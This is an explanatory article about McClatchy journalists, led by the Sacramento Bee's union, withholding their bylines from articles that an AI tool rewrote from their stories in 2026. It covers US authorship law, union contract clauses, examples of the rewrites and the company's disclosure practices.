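# McClatchy reporters' refusal to put their names on AI-written articles

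## McClatchy, bylines and union contracts before the dispute

McClatchy is one of the largest newspaper companies in the United States. It owns about 30 papers, including the Sacramento Bee, the Miami Herald, the Kansas City Star and the Charlotte Observer. Early in 2026 it began giving its newsrooms the content scaling agent (CSA), a tool built on Anthropic's language model Claude that turns reporters' published stories into new articles. In March, journalists at the Sacramento Bee told managers they could not use the journalists' names on those articles, TheWrap reported in *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. Colleagues at other McClatchy papers followed, and the dispute led to formal union complaints and new contract terms on AI. In the autumn the company laid off more than 90 unionized workers and presented a plan to rebuild itself around AI.

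The Bee's journalists used a contract right to keep their names off articles, but this did not stop the paper from publishing the articles. US law gives staff reporters very little control over their articles or the names on them, so most of what the journalists could do in 2026 depended on what their union had already negotiated into the contract at each paper.

### The company

One family ran McClatchy from 1857 until 2020. In 2006 the company bought the Knight-Ridder chain for $4.5 billion, just as the newspaper business went into steep decline, and the debt from that purchase eventually led it to file for bankruptcy protection in February 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chatham announces plan to buy newspaper publisher McClatchy* (2020). Chatham Asset Management, a New Jersey hedge fund that was already McClatchy's largest shareholder and lender, bought the company.

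The $312 million price consisted of $49 million in cash and a $263 million "credit bid," meaning that Chatham paid with debt McClatchy already owed it (Neuffer, 2020, *McClatchy Files Asset Purchase Agreement with Chatham Asset Management*). The sale closed on September 4, 2020. Chatham had pledged to keep all 30 papers open, retain the staff at their base salaries and honor the union contracts. The rival bidder, the hedge fund Alden, would have cut roughly 1,000 of 2,800 jobs, according to a McClatchy court filing described by Poynter (2020).

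The pledge covered existing contracts but not the ones that followed. In talks at the Sacramento Bee after the sale, the company proposed tying reporters' raises to the number of clicks on their stories. The paper's guild appealed to the public for support and the company dropped the idea, according to the guild's parent local in *Sacramento Bee Guild, McClatchy reach tentative agreement*.

### What a byline asserts

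A byline is the line at the top of an article that names who wrote it. In Ritea's *The Protest That Knows No Name*, Tony Winton, then president of the union at the Associated Press (AP), said that an AP byline shows other newsrooms "who's doing the work". He added that an AP story without a byline is usually a slightly rewritten story from another newspaper.

A byline also shows who is accountable for a story. Bylines became common in the early 20th century, and according to Slate's *What's the Point of a Byline Strike?* (2004), writers soon demanded the right to remove their names from stories that editors had changed too much. The same worry applies to AI. Smith (2026), in *The Scapegoat*, imagined an AI rewrite that contains an error and runs under a reporter's byline. The reporter would face the abuse, or the defamation suit, for sentences that somebody else's software produced.

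Reporters who withhold their bylines still do the work and draw their salaries, and the paper runs their articles with no name or with a label such as "Staff Report". This makes withholding bylines much safer than a walkout, but also weaker. How much weaker is hard to establish, because most of the testimony that it works comes from union members.

In the best-documented case from before AI, 99 percent of Washington Post reporters took their names off their stories in June 2002, after talks over a new three-year contract broke down. The paper kept publishing. PBS (2002) reported that its chief negotiator, Patricia Dunn, conceded that reporters "have the right to withhold their bylines". The two sides later settled, and Post writers credited the protest with bringing management back to the table. Walter Pincus, a Post reporter who did not take part, called such protests "silly" because only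 reporters pay attention to bylines. Slate could find no count of canceled subscriptions and thought the number was probably low. It argued more persuasively that management could see from the missing bylines exactly how many of its reporters backed the union.

The Post's reporters were arguing over a labor contract, not the stories themselves. A dispute at the Toledo Blade, in Ohio, comes closer to McClatchy's because it was about what the paper printed. Poynter reported that the Blade's owner honored reporters' requests to remove their names while insisting that ownership, not the guild, controlled the content.

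### What the law leaves to the reporter

McClatchy took the same view of content. Smith quoted Kathy Vetter, its chief of staff for local news, as saying at a meeting on March 17, 2026, "We have every right to use their work" and "It belongs to us."

US law treats an article that an employee writes as part of the job as a "work made for hire". The employer owns the copyright unless the two sides have agreed otherwise in writing. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire*, the employer also counts as the author. The company is therefore the legal author of a Sacramento Bee story and may shorten or rewrite it, or have software do so, without asking the reporter.

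Many countries soften this with "moral rights", which stay with the human creator whoever holds the copyright. The United States has a version, but it covers only visual art. Section 106A of the U.S. Code lets visual artists keep their names off works they did not create, and off their own works after a distortion that would harm their reputation. The Code's definition of visual art excludes newspapers, electronic publications and any work made for hire, and all three exclusions apply to a staff reporter's online article.

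Before 2003, according to *Naming Rights* (2013), an author could often also use the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, to contest a misleading use or omission of their name, even after selling the copyright. The act forbids a "false designation of origin" for goods. The U.S. Supreme Court ended most of these claims in *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp* (2003). Fox had let the copyright lapse on a 1949 television series about the Second World War. Dastar, a small video company, bought tapes of the series, cut them to a little over half their length, and sold the result as its own production with no mention of the original. Fox sued over the missing credit and lost, 8–0. The Court held that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical item for sale, not the author of the ideas or words in it.

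*Dastar* concerned a missing credit, though, and the McClatchy reporters objected to an unwanted one. In one later case, which Tushnet (2017) discussed in *Don't try to make a Lanham Act case out of a copyright case*, a court thought the ruling covered both, so a writer could not sue under the Lanham Act whether a publisher had credited copied text to someone else or to the writer. Tushnet (2019), in *You can't plead false advertising to get around Dastar*, nonetheless called the two situations "arguably different enough to demand different treatment". The Supreme Court itself had noted that a company might face liability for naming a creator if the credit implied that the creator approved of the copy. A reporter's name on an AI rewrite could imply that approval.

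Two more possibilities remain, and neither is solid. Section 1202 of the copyright statute bars people from falsifying or removing an author's name, but only when they do it to enable or conceal infringement, as the Authors Guild (2017) pointed out to the Copyright Office. A company that rewrites articles it owns does not infringe copyright. The right of publicity, a body of state law, bars the use of a person's identity for commercial purposes without consent. In March 2026 the investigative journalist Julia Angwin sued the owner of the writing tool Grammarly for presenting AI feedback under the names of real writers, including hers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting 'Expert' Feedback* (2026). But Angwin did not work for the company she sued, and whether these laws forbid an employer's credit line on a news article is an open question. The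 laws also differ from state to state.

That leaves the contract as the source of any right to withhold a byline. Slate reported in 2004 that most recent labor rulings had treated bylines as the journalists' own property, but it named none of the rulings. It also reported that the Wall Street Journal's owner let reporters withhold their names while denying that they had any contractual right to do so. A contract clause would protect reporters better than an employer's tolerance. Most individual writers cannot get such a clause because publishers tend to offer them take-it-or-leave-it terms, as the Authors Guild complained, but staff reporters with a union can bargain for one together.

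### One newsroom, one contract

The NewsGuild, the main union of US newspaper journalists, bargains paper by paper through its regional locals. The Pacific Media Workers Guild's *Agreement Between The McClatchy Company, LLC, Publisher of The Fresno Bee* (2022) makes that local the "exclusive bargaining representative" of the Fresno Bee's editorial staff only. In South Carolina, the Washington-Baltimore News Guild's (2023) contract for The State excludes regional staff "employed by other McClatchy newsrooms". The same local's *Island Packet Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2023), for another McClatchy paper in the state, has nearly the same exclusion.

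Each newsroom is a separate bargaining unit, and its contract expires on its own date. McClatchy has no duty to merge the units, and its employees cannot bargain as a coalition. *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) quotes Karlee Van De Venter, a reporter and union steward at the Tri-City Herald in Washington State, as saying that a coalition "would make sense for us", since the company sets policy for all its papers at once. The closest thing to an exception is a Pacific Northwest guild that has negotiated over AI for papers in both Idaho and Washington. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that thirteen McClatchy papers have no union. The arrangement suits the company because it can send a new tool to every newsroom within weeks, while a concession won in Sacramento applies only there.

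Many of these contracts require the employer to notify the union before introducing a major new technology, normally 30 days ahead. The company otherwise keeps the power to make such changes. The Washington-Baltimore News Guild's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2023), which covers the Charlotte Observer from 2022 to 2025, lets management "introduce new and improved methods" wherever the agreement does not restrict it. Notice gives a guild time to ask questions and raise objections, but not the power to block the technology.

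The Charlotte contract also reserves newsroom work for the employees it covers, even when "new or modified processes or equipment" perform that work. A guild could therefore argue that rewriting a story is still newsroom work when software does it. But the same paragraph leaves the employer free to make technological changes, which the company could cite in response.

When a guild believes the company has broken the contract, it files a grievance, a formal complaint that can end in arbitration, where a neutral outsider decides. Under the Charlotte contract the steps run as follows:

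1. The guild files in writing within 28 days of the event, or of the day it should reasonably have known about it.
2. The two sides meet within 14 days, and the company replies in writing within another 14.
3. The guild has 14 days to appeal. A second meeting follows within 14 days, with at least one manager who was not at the first, and a second written reply within 14 more.
4. The guild then has 30 days to demand binding arbitration. If the sides cannot agree on an arbitrator, they take turns striking names from a list of nine until one is left.

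If both sides use all the time allowed, 100 days pass between the filing of a grievance and the demand for an arbitrator, and the hearing comes after that. The guild loses the grievance if it misses a deadline, while a missed deadline by the company moves the case to the next step. An arbitrator can rule that McClatchy should have given notice of a tool but cannot set the terms of the next contract, so the guild has to wait for bargaining to seek new rules on using the tool.

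### Automation before the content scaling agent

McClatchy had been automating some of its articles for more than four years by the time of the dispute. On October 15, 2021, five days after the Miami Herald's real estate reporter announced his departure, the paper published its first story under the byline "Miami Herald Bot", according to the Miami New Times. The story was about a house sale, and two more appeared together a couple of minutes later. The software inserted structured data on property sales into templates, as a note at the end of a Miami Herald story explained that autumn. The paper ran hundreds of these stories, the last in November 2023. McClatchy later built a similar bot for hurricanes. The byline on the real estate stories accurately credited the software, and no reporter had to answer for them.

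With generative AI, McClatchy's newer products began to draw on its reporters' published articles. One kind, which the company called "curations", gathered several articles into a list of short summaries with links. Editors usually reviewed the lists, but the reporters mostly did not see them before publication. In June 2025, one such list in the Idaho Statesman wrongly announced that a Boise brewery was closing. The brewery had planned to close in January and had reversed the decision in February, and the Statesman's reporters had covered both decisions correctly. A co-owner told The Stranger, for *The McClatchy News Group Is Pushing AI. Their Union Is Pushing Back*, that sales had since fallen by 20 to 50 percent, depending on the month. The brewery's own earlier closing notice may account for part of the drop.

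A case at the Tacoma News Tribune, in Washington State, more closely resembled what happened in 2026. A reporter had written a light story about Buddy, a golden retriever who rides in a motorcycle sidecar. Colleagues noticed a second version on the paper's website, with whole paragraphs subtly reworded. Local readers of the original would have understood that Buddy lived in nearby Gig Harbor, but the new version was written for readers anywhere. Nobody had told the newsroom. "It was a test," Kristine Sherred, the paper's food reporter and a union officer, told the Columbia Journalism Review, "but it was a test that was happening with our work".

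McClatchy also bought AI tools from other companies, including Nota's products for writing social media posts and search-friendly headlines. Nota also ran 11 local news sites. On April 2, 2026, days after the Bee journalists' refusal, Poynter (2026) reported finding more than 70 stories on those sites that used local journalists' work without credit. TheWrap cited the episode as a case of McClatchy's AI tools plagiarizing, which is a little imprecise, because the copying took place on Nota's sites, not in McClatchy's papers, and one of Nota's editors admitted to feeding other outlets' articles into the software. McClatchy was among the victims, as three of the stories closely resembled articles in its own Kansas City Star. One still contained a sentence explaining that "The Star" was not naming the students involved, though it mentioned the paper nowhere else.

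## How the content scaling agent turns one story into several

The content scaling agent works from McClatchy's own published articles, unlike the software on Nota's sites, which took from rival newsrooms. TheWrap reported that the Miami Herald and the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania were among the first papers to use it. Most of the public detail about the tool comes from TheWrap's follow-up article, *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, which draws on screenshots of it and several people's accounts of a March 17 staff meeting.

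### From a web address to a draft

An editor, or sometimes a reporter, starts by giving the tool the web address of a story on a McClatchy site. Several addresses at once can produce a roundup. The user then chooses up to five target audiences and a length between 200 and 1,500 words. The tool writes a draft that follows the newsroom's style guide, and a person has to review it before the paper publishes it. The drafts come in four main forms:

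- A "What to Know" summary reduces the story to bullet points, for newsletters, social media and readers with little time.
- An audience version retells the story for a particular group. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the Sacramento Bee and vice chair of its union, gave CapRadio, a public radio station in Sacramento, the example of a story about a change in the city's school district. The tool might produce a version with a headline and angle for parents.
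- A "discover explainer" is an article of 400 to 800 words that uses phrases chosen to do well on Google.
- A video script adapts the story for a reporter to turn into a short video.

On the tool's pages, McClatchy describes it as "a writing partner that handles the mechanical work of content adaptation". Journalists are supposed to keep responsibility for judgment, voice and storytelling. McClatchy also tells them, "You author the research draft", though this "draft" is a finished article that the paper has already edited and published. Changing a story's angle is more than mechanical work, because someone has to decide which facts matter to the new audience and which go at the top. For a version aimed at parents, the tool makes the first attempt at both decisions.

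Lange described the tool as "sandboxed", meaning it should draw only on the stories the user gives it. If so, it has less room to invent things than a chatbot that searches the open internet. *Erroneous AI* (Setty, 2026) reports that McClatchy goes further, telling its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". But a tool that reads only one story can still muddle it, and in April the Bee had to remove a sentence from an AI rewrite for that reason.

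McClatchy may also extend the tool beyond published stories. Eric Nelson, its vice president of local news, said the company was experimenting with creating articles from reporters' notes, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Newspaper Chain's Reporters Withhold Their Bylines to Protest 'AI-Assisted' Articles*. Editors can now check a rewrite against an article that a person wrote. They would have no such article to check against if the software wrote the first version from notes.

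McClatchy and some of its journalists disagree about whether the tool saves time. A labor negotiator for the company told the Bee's guild by email that the tool lets journalists "spend more time on original reporting" instead of writing alternate versions by hand. It saves that time only if they would otherwise have written those versions. Setty reported that company policy also requires the reporters behind the original story to check the rewrite against their own material. Several McClatchy journalists told the reporter Mark Keierleber that this checking had added to their workload, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*. Neither side gave figures. At the Charlotte Observer, the union and newsroom leaders agreed that reporters need not use the tool.

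### Publix scales and a closed museum

The clearest example of what the tool does to a story comes from Miami. On April 9, Howard Cohen, the Herald's consumer trends reporter, published nearly 1,100 words on the big green scales that customers of Publix, Florida's largest grocery chain, have used since 1930. The Miami Herald's *‘If I want to weigh myself, I go to Publix.’* (2026) opens with John Bonaby, a 61-year-old who has been paving a driveway in Coral Gables, about 35 miles from home, and stops at a Publix to weigh himself. He has a scale at home, but his children keep taking it. A few paragraphs later, Cohen reports that the manufacturer stopped making the scales in 2015, so the last of them will eventually go out of service. He then recounts their history, including how travelers in 2001 broke so many by weighing luggage that Publix threatened to remove them from its Miami-Dade stores.

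The AI version, the Miami Herald's *Are Publix scales disappearing from supermarkets?* (2026), appeared on April 17. It is 212 words long, including a note about AI at the end, and has a two-sentence introduction, a link to Cohen's story and four bullet points. These cover the founder's first scales, the end of production, the new stores without scales and the move from the back of the stores to the front. The AI version leaves out Bonaby and the luggage, and it replaces the Publix spokeswoman, whom Cohen quotes by name, with "the chain says".

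Everything in the summary comes from Cohen's story or follows from it, which supports McClatchy's claim about invented facts, at least for this article. But the summary does make small changes. Cohen wrote that *most* of the other new stores would have no scale, while in the summary, new stores are opening without them. The summary keeps the fact that Publix scales have always been free but drops the coin-operated scales in other shops, which were the reason to mention it. Cohen also wrote that the founder put scales at the front of his stores in 1930, and later that they originally stood at the back. The bullets avoid this inconsistency by mentioning only the back.

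The summary would help a reader who wants to know what is happening to the scales, but it would do little to explain why people are fond of them, which was the focus of most of Cohen's story.

Two articles in the Centre Daily Times show a different kind of rewrite. According to What's New in Publishing, a reporter had written about renovations at the Pennsylvania Military Museum and made clear that it would not reopen until the following year. The tool later reworked the story for people looking for something to do over Memorial Day weekend. The new article kept the central fact that the museum was closed, but its subject was a holiday outing instead of the renovations. It added bullet points and little new information.

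What's New in Publishing thought the piece was meant to attract search traffic, not to meet a real need. That is a little harsh, since people planning a visit need to know the museum is closed. But the original story had already reported the closure, and the new article made it look like fresh holiday news.

Another rewrite in the same paper closely resembles the Publix summary. In *A Newspaper Is Allegedly Slapping Humans’ Names on AI Stories*, Pearl found that it consisted of two short paragraphs, five bullets and a link to the original, which had just under 1,200 words and six graphics full of data.

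### What executives told the staff

The meeting on March 17 lasted an hour. Rajiv Pant, who had earlier run technology at both the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, had led the tool's development. He presented it as "Grammarly on steroids". Nelson followed with a live demonstration, which stalled because Claude was down.

The comparison with Grammarly understates what the CSA does. Grammarly suggests changes to a text its user is writing, and the user can accept or refuse each one before anyone else reads it. The CSA produces a separate article from an already public text, and the person running it may be an editor who wrote none of the original.

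Nelson was more direct about the purpose: "We need more stories and we need more inventory." In online publishing, inventory usually means the advertising space on a site's pages, and every new article adds some. He also argued that the tool could improve coverage by suggesting angles that a reporter with "blinders on" had missed. He said some of the new versions had done better than the originals, but TheWrap did not report what measure he used. He said journalists who experimented with the tool were "going to win" and those who were "defiant" would "fall behind".

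At a later town hall, McClatchy's chief executive, Tony Hunter, said that changes at Google had cut traffic to the company's papers by 40 percent, according to Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?*. He attributed half of the loss to people using newer AI "answer engines" instead of Google, and the other half to the AI summaries Google now puts above its search results. Revenue was down $34 million from the year before, What's New in Publishing reported. Executives at the town hall presented AI tools as critical to keeping the company going, and told reluctant journalists to accept AI-written articles or see their jobs disappear.

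One employee found it ironic that Hunter complained about Google's AI summaries while promoting McClatchy's own. But Google summarizes other companies' articles and may keep the reader, while the CSA summarizes articles that McClatchy owns and links to them on the same site. McClatchy can profit from a reader who stops at the summary, though the reporter whose full story goes unread may feel much the same about both kinds of summary.

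Some evidence suggests that the tool brings in readers. In April it wrote four of the company's five most popular articles, according to What's New in Publishing. The evidence is much weaker that it will ultimately bring in new subscribers, as executives had told staff it would, according to the New York Times. The company had begun to lose digital subscribers by the time of the town hall, and by November their number had fallen 17 percent in a year, according to *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026). The tool may have had nothing to do with the losses, which began while search traffic was collapsing. Still, someone who reads one summary after a Google search has not shown much interest in paying for a local newspaper.

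### The rule on names

Kathy Vetter, the chief of staff for local news, said at the March meeting that if reporters' contracts gave them no right to remove their bylines from the new articles, "we're going to use their name". Reporters who had that right could withhold their names, but the paper would still rewrite their stories, and the editor who did so could take the byline. She added that she was not asking anyone to get into "fist fights" over it.

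The Centre Daily Times, which has no union, ran its rewrites with the words "reporting by" and the reporter's name, followed by a statement that the story was "produced with AI assistance".

Vetter described losing a byline as bad for the reporter, saying that those who refused "don't get credit". She seems to have assumed that most reporters would want the credit. Ten days later, the Bee's journalists in effect asked not to be credited.

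She preferred reporters' names to labels such as "AI-produced", which she argued played down the work people had put into the original story. "I'm not going to give the AI credit for all the reporting," she said. In her view, the tool only reformatted that work, and was "faster and more accurate than doing it manually". Nelson added a commercial reason, saying a reporter's name would show "authority" to Google.

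Vetter's argument is partly right. Cohen found Bonaby and questioned Publix, so a credit line that mentioned only software would mislead readers about where the facts came from. But Lange objected to signing "stories we did not actually write". A credit line can distinguish the reporting from the writing, as the Herald's did with the words "produced using AI based on original work by", followed by the reporter's name.

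Vetter's account of the tool is also in tension with Nelson's. If it only reformats stories, as Vetter described, the reporter is still more or less the author and the AI deserves no mention. If it finds angles the reporter missed, as Nelson said, it is doing part of a writer's job, and readers might reasonably want to know that AI was used. The Publix summary fits Vetter's description fairly well, and the museum article fits Nelson's.

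Vetter said that some reporters at the Wichita Eagle and at the News & Observer in Raleigh, North Carolina, had chosen to put their ordinary bylines on articles from the tool because they were "substantially reworking the draft", and that they saw no need to mention AI assistance. This is a stronger case for a byline than the Publix summary would be, because a reporter who rewrites a draft line by line can answer for every sentence in it. But the account is Vetter's, and TheWrap did not quote any of the reporters. It is also unclear how free the choice was, since reporters whose contracts gave them no right to refuse would have had their names on the articles anyway, and so had good reason to rework the drafts first.

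### What readers learn about the AI

McClatchy's published AI guidelines base labeling on how much the AI contributed, whereas Vetter based it on how much the reporter changed the text afterwards. In *To our readers*, last revised in spring 2025, the company promised a "clear notice" wherever AI had "a substantial impact on a story". The notice would appear at the beginning, for instance in the byline, and again at the end with an explanation of how the newsroom had used the technology. If the tool picks the angle and the order of the facts and a reporter then rewrites most of the sentences, the guidelines would seem to require a notice, but Vetter's approach would allow the paper to leave it out.

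Drafts of the discover explainer used to come with an AI disclaimer already in place, but after an April 7 update to the tool, reporters had to add one by hand. The update did not forbid disclosure or change the published guidelines, but a reporter in a hurry would now produce an unlabeled article by default. The change affected the format written for Google, whose readers may never have seen the original story. TheWrap did not report the same change for the other formats, and the Publix summary, published ten days after the update, still carried a note that the Herald had used "a proprietary tool powered by artificial intelligence" and that its journalists had reviewed the result.

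TheWrap reported that the guidelines disappeared from the Herald's site in April and that their address led to an error page. It treated this and the update as signs that the company was retreating from disclosure. The update is better evidence than the disappearance, because the company may only have moved the page. The same text, with a publication date of April 1, 2026, is on the Herald's site and on the site of the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, another McClatchy paper. CapRadio was still quoting the policy on April 24.

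McClatchy's AI policy page no longer describes what the company does. It mentions AI summaries but not versions for chosen audiences or explainers written for Google. It also assures readers that the company's automated content "does not use that type of technology" that can "hallucinate", or make up facts, because people write all the phrases first. That was true of the Miami Herald Bot, but the CSA uses Claude, which composes its own sentences. When CapRadio asked how McClatchy had built the CSA, the Bee's executive editor, Chris Fusco, declined to say more than the policy does. The station then quoted the old assurance in its story about the CSA and said McClatchy's model "might not hallucinate".

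## Sacramento Bee: the first refusal

When the content scaling agent reached the Sacramento Bee, the paper's journalists had a new union contract. They had ratified it in February 2026, and it included terms on AI, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). Pay was still in dispute on January 29, when the Sacramento Bee News Guild (2026) complained in posts that management's latest offer would leave seven local journalists earning little enough to qualify for low-income housing.

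McClatchy may already have been using the tool at other papers by then. TheWrap says only that the "quiet rollout" at the first few papers began "earlier this year". If it began in January or February, the company was introducing the tool at some papers while it negotiated AI terms in Sacramento.

### From March 20 to April 1

Ariane Lange, the union's vice chair, first heard about the Bee's use of the tool on March 20, when she learned the paper had asked some of her colleagues to work on it. The union requested a meeting the same day. It believed the Bee's top editors had broken a clause requiring advance notice of a new generative AI tool.

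Chris Fusco, the executive editor, and Scott Lebar, another editor, met with teams of journalists to explain the tool and take questions. The journalists still feared it would damage the paper's credibility. Thirty-one of the union's 35 members sent management a letter on March 27 saying they would withhold their bylines from anything the tool produced.

CapRadio gives a different count, "more than 30 of the 40 journalists" at the paper. That count may include people outside the union, such as journalists who have not joined and editors who cannot. Eighty-nine percent of the union's members supported the letter, or about 78 percent of the newsroom if there were 40 journalists.

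No AI-made story had run under a Bee reporter's name when TheWrap first reported the protest. Kathy Vetter had said on March 17 that the company would put reporters' names on such stories wherever a contract allowed it, and the journalists were trying to prevent that. What's New in Publishing later wrote that the tool was publishing AI-written stories "under reporters' bylines". That fits what Vetter said about the papers in Wichita and Raleigh, but it doesn't fit the Bee.

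The Bee ran an AI-written story on March 31 without a reporter's name. The next day Fusco met the union's leaders and confirmed that the paper would not add reporters' bylines to stories from the tool. His assurance covered every reporter, including the few who had not signed the letter.

The two sides also discussed letting reporters write their own version of a story. A reporter could honestly sign that version, but the company would not save the time it had hoped to. TheWrap does not report whether anyone took up the idea.

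Lange said she appreciated that Fusco had kept to the contract, but that this did not settle the staff's larger worries about McClatchy's use of AI. "On some level, it is a fight," she said.

### What the contract lets reporters stop

The clause behind the letter lets a reporter keep their byline off a story by protesting in advance, according to TheWrap. The same union local's contract with McClatchy at the Modesto Bee suggests how such a clause works (Pacific Media Workers Guild, 2024). The company may not use "an employee's byline or credit line" over the employee's "advance protest", and a request to withhold it must be "for professional reasons only".

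The Sacramento clause may differ, though the two contracts probably share some language. The Modesto agreement's section on hiring includes a sentence about how multilingual journalists improve "the Sacramento Bee's journalism", presumably copied from the Sacramento contract.

If Sacramento's clause also requires professional reasons, the journalists could easily have met that requirement. A reporter who declines to sign sentences written by software is making a professional judgment about authorship and accuracy. Reporters protesting over pay would have a weaker case. Associated Press staff once withheld their bylines for a day over the company's contract offers, and about 110 of 115 bureaus took part, according to the CWA, the NewsGuild's parent union. Under the Modesto wording, the AP could have argued that their reasons were not professional.

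The Bee's journalists sent one letter covering all future articles because they had to protest in advance. Reporters normally know when their own stories are about to run, but an editor can make an AI version from a story that is weeks old, and its reporter might not hear about it in time to object. Fusco accepted the general protest, though he could perhaps have insisted on a separate one each time, since the clause as TheWrap describes it concerns "a story".

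The clause gives reporters no say over whether the paper makes or publishes the AI version, but journalists elsewhere were still bargaining for something similar. At EdSource, a nonprofit outlet that covers California education, union members rallied in April for the right to remove their names from stories that involved AI without their consent. They also wanted a union veto over new generative AI tools, which would have let them stop the articles too. The union at the New York Times asked for the right to remove a byline when the paper had used AI without the reporter's knowledge. Times management rejected or altered most of the union's AI proposals, one of its negotiators told Columbia Journalism Review.

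If the notice clause in the Bee's contract requires the 30 days that are normal at McClatchy, notice given on March 20 would have kept the tool out of the paper until April 19. The Bee published an AI story eleven days after Lange first heard of the tool. In April the union filed a grievance over the lack of notice.

Accounts of the clause differ in a way that could matter to an arbitrator. TheWrap first described it as covering a new generative AI tool. Its later article, and Columbia Journalism Review's, described the grievances as based on notice of major technological changes. A clause that names generative AI would be easier for the union to use, because under the other wording McClatchy could argue that software for reformatting stories is not a major change. Vetter's remark that the tool was only "reformatting" the work would support that argument.

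A month's warning might also have helped McClatchy introduce the tool better. Gina Chua, who runs a journalism center at the City University of New York, told TheWrap that companies do better when they win over employees before changing how those employees work. At the Bee, some journalists were working on the tool before their union had discussed it with management.

Whether the contract protects against layoffs caused by AI is less clear. TheWrap and Columbia Journalism Review mention no such protection at the Bee, and the Modesto contract makes the company "the sole judge" of how many employees it needs. Unions have found this protection hard to win. At ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, the union authorized a strike in March partly because management refused to ban AI-related layoffs.

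Even if layoffs caused by AI were banned, the union would still have to prove why somebody had lost their job. The Bee cut its staff deeply in September, and Walters (2026), in *Sacramento Bee slashes staff as Gov. Gavin Newsom weighs state aid*, placed the cuts in the context of a long newspaper war, the bankruptcy and the loss of advertising to the internet. A company with that history can nearly always point to a cause other than AI.

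### The credit lines that replaced bylines

The story of March 31 carried the words "edited by Sacramento Bee staff" and "produced with AI assistance". By the end of April, Columbia Journalism Review had found two versions:

- "Edited by", followed by the editor's name, and then "story produced with AI assistance".
- "The Sacramento Bee staff, summary produced with AI assistance".

The stories also disclosed the AI tool in a note at the bottom, TheWrap reported.

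The version with an editor's name is the most informative about the AI article. It names someone who handled the text and can answer for it, without presenting the editor as its author. It does not credit the reporter who gathered the facts. Vetter had said reporters would lose that credit if they refused.

The version crediting "The Sacramento Bee staff" fits the refusal less well, because it credits as a group the paper's unionized journalists, nearly all of whom had declined to put their names on these articles. The credit probably breaks no promise, since the contract right concerns an individual's name. But a reader would reasonably conclude that the newsroom had written the summary together, with some help from software.

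CapRadio described the labels differently, saying they presented the stories as based on a reporter's original work. The Miami Herald uses similar wording and names the reporter. CapRadio's screenshot of a Bee story showed an editor's credit and no reporter's byline, so the station may have been describing a reference elsewhere in the article or confusing the two papers.

A reporter may object to any use of their name on an AI article, even in a label saying they wrote only the original. The Modesto clause covers a "credit line" as well as a byline. Newspapers often use "credit line" for a photographer's credit, but a reporter could argue that it also covers "based on original work by". If the Sacramento clause has the same words, the Bee had good reason to leave reporters' names out of its labels.

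### Lange's arguments and the company's answers

Lange became the main public voice of the refusal. Her first argument was about readers' trust. She told TheWrap that managers had described the tool as an experiment, and that the staff had replied that "the imperiled guinea pig is our credibility". She told CapRadio that the company wanted to use readers' trust in its reporters to support a tool those reporters did not believe in.

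Vetter argued that the reporters had earned the credit. "It's your blood, sweat, and tears in there," she told staff at an online training session in April, according to several reporters who attended. She said that giving the credit to AI "hurts my heart". This reasonably answers a fear of losing recognition, but Lange was worried about getting too much of it. She did not want readers to think that the reporters "sign off on this".

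Lange has the stronger argument. A byline shows more than where the facts came from, and a reporter who does not stand behind an article should not have to appear to. Still, withholding bylines protects the reporters' credibility much more than the paper's. The articles remain on the Bee's website, and a reader who finds a mistake in one may trust the next Bee story less, whoever wrote it.

Her argument about sources is harder to answer by changing the label. Lange has reported on domestic violence and sexual assault, and since 2024 she has documented every traffic death on Sacramento's city streets. For that work, she asks families to talk to her on what may be the worst day of their lives. She said she could tell them they could trust her, but would also have to explain that her employer might feed their story to a chatbot and turn it into "five key takeaways".

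McClatchy gave no public answer to this and did not respond to questions from TheWrap, CapRadio or Columbia Journalism Review. A family that agrees to an interview with Lange has some idea of the article she will write, but no reason to expect a second one from her paper that reduces the death to bullet points. That is true even though, as McClatchy could have pointed out, the original story is already public and any reader can paste it into a chatbot.

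Djordje Padejski, who teaches about AI and journalism at Stanford and Arizona State, told CapRadio that even people can distort important points when they summarize other reporters' work. An editor's summary of a story about a death could also hurt the family. The company could have addressed much of Lange's objection by excluding stories about deaths and abuse from any kind of rewriting. It evidently had no such rule in April, when the Bee used the tool on an article about sexual assault allegations against the congressman Eric Swalwell.

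Lange also argued that because every AI story needs editing, the tool would leave already "swamped" editors less time for the reporting that mattered most. She said managers had "strong-armed" some reporters into editing AI stories based on their own articles, and that these AI stories already contained errors.

The company's labor negotiator answered that the tool saves time, which is doubtful if nobody would have written the extra versions by hand. The right to withhold a byline does not excuse anyone from checking the AI articles. The Modesto contract forbids an "unreasonable volume of work", which might give a guild another way to object if the load became heavy, though it would have to show why the load was unreasonable.

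Lange also said the initiative "places quantity over quality". Eric Nelson had been open about wanting more stories, which he saw as a way to offer new angles and reach new audiences. Lange considered the extra articles "watered-down" and meant to attract clicks, and she said the practice felt "a little exploitative".

She acknowledged that she sometimes writes with a particular audience in mind, and said her newsroom did not oppose every use of AI. Her objection is strongest when a new version only shortens the old one to attract search traffic. A version for parents that explained what a school district's decision meant for their children could be useful, if someone checked it properly.

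### How far the refusal spread

By the end of April, unions representing journalists at the Miami Herald, the Kansas City Star, the Idaho Statesman and several papers in Washington State had, like the Bee's, filed grievances over notice of the tool. Whether reporters withheld their names varied more from paper to paper, because it depended on each contract and on what the reporters wanted. The Bee is the only paper where TheWrap and Columbia Journalism Review describe reporters withholding their names completely. Reporters' names still appeared on AI stories at the Herald and the Centre Daily Times and, by Vetter's account, in Wichita and Raleigh.

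Bryan Clark, an opinion writer and union officer at the Idaho Statesman, said reporters there also feared they would fall behind in page views, which newsroom leaders track, if they refused to put their bylines on AI stories. A colleague who accepted the byline might look more productive without having done any more reporting. This gives each reporter a reason to accept even if most of them dislike the tool, and may be why a joint letter worked better at the Bee than individual protests would have.

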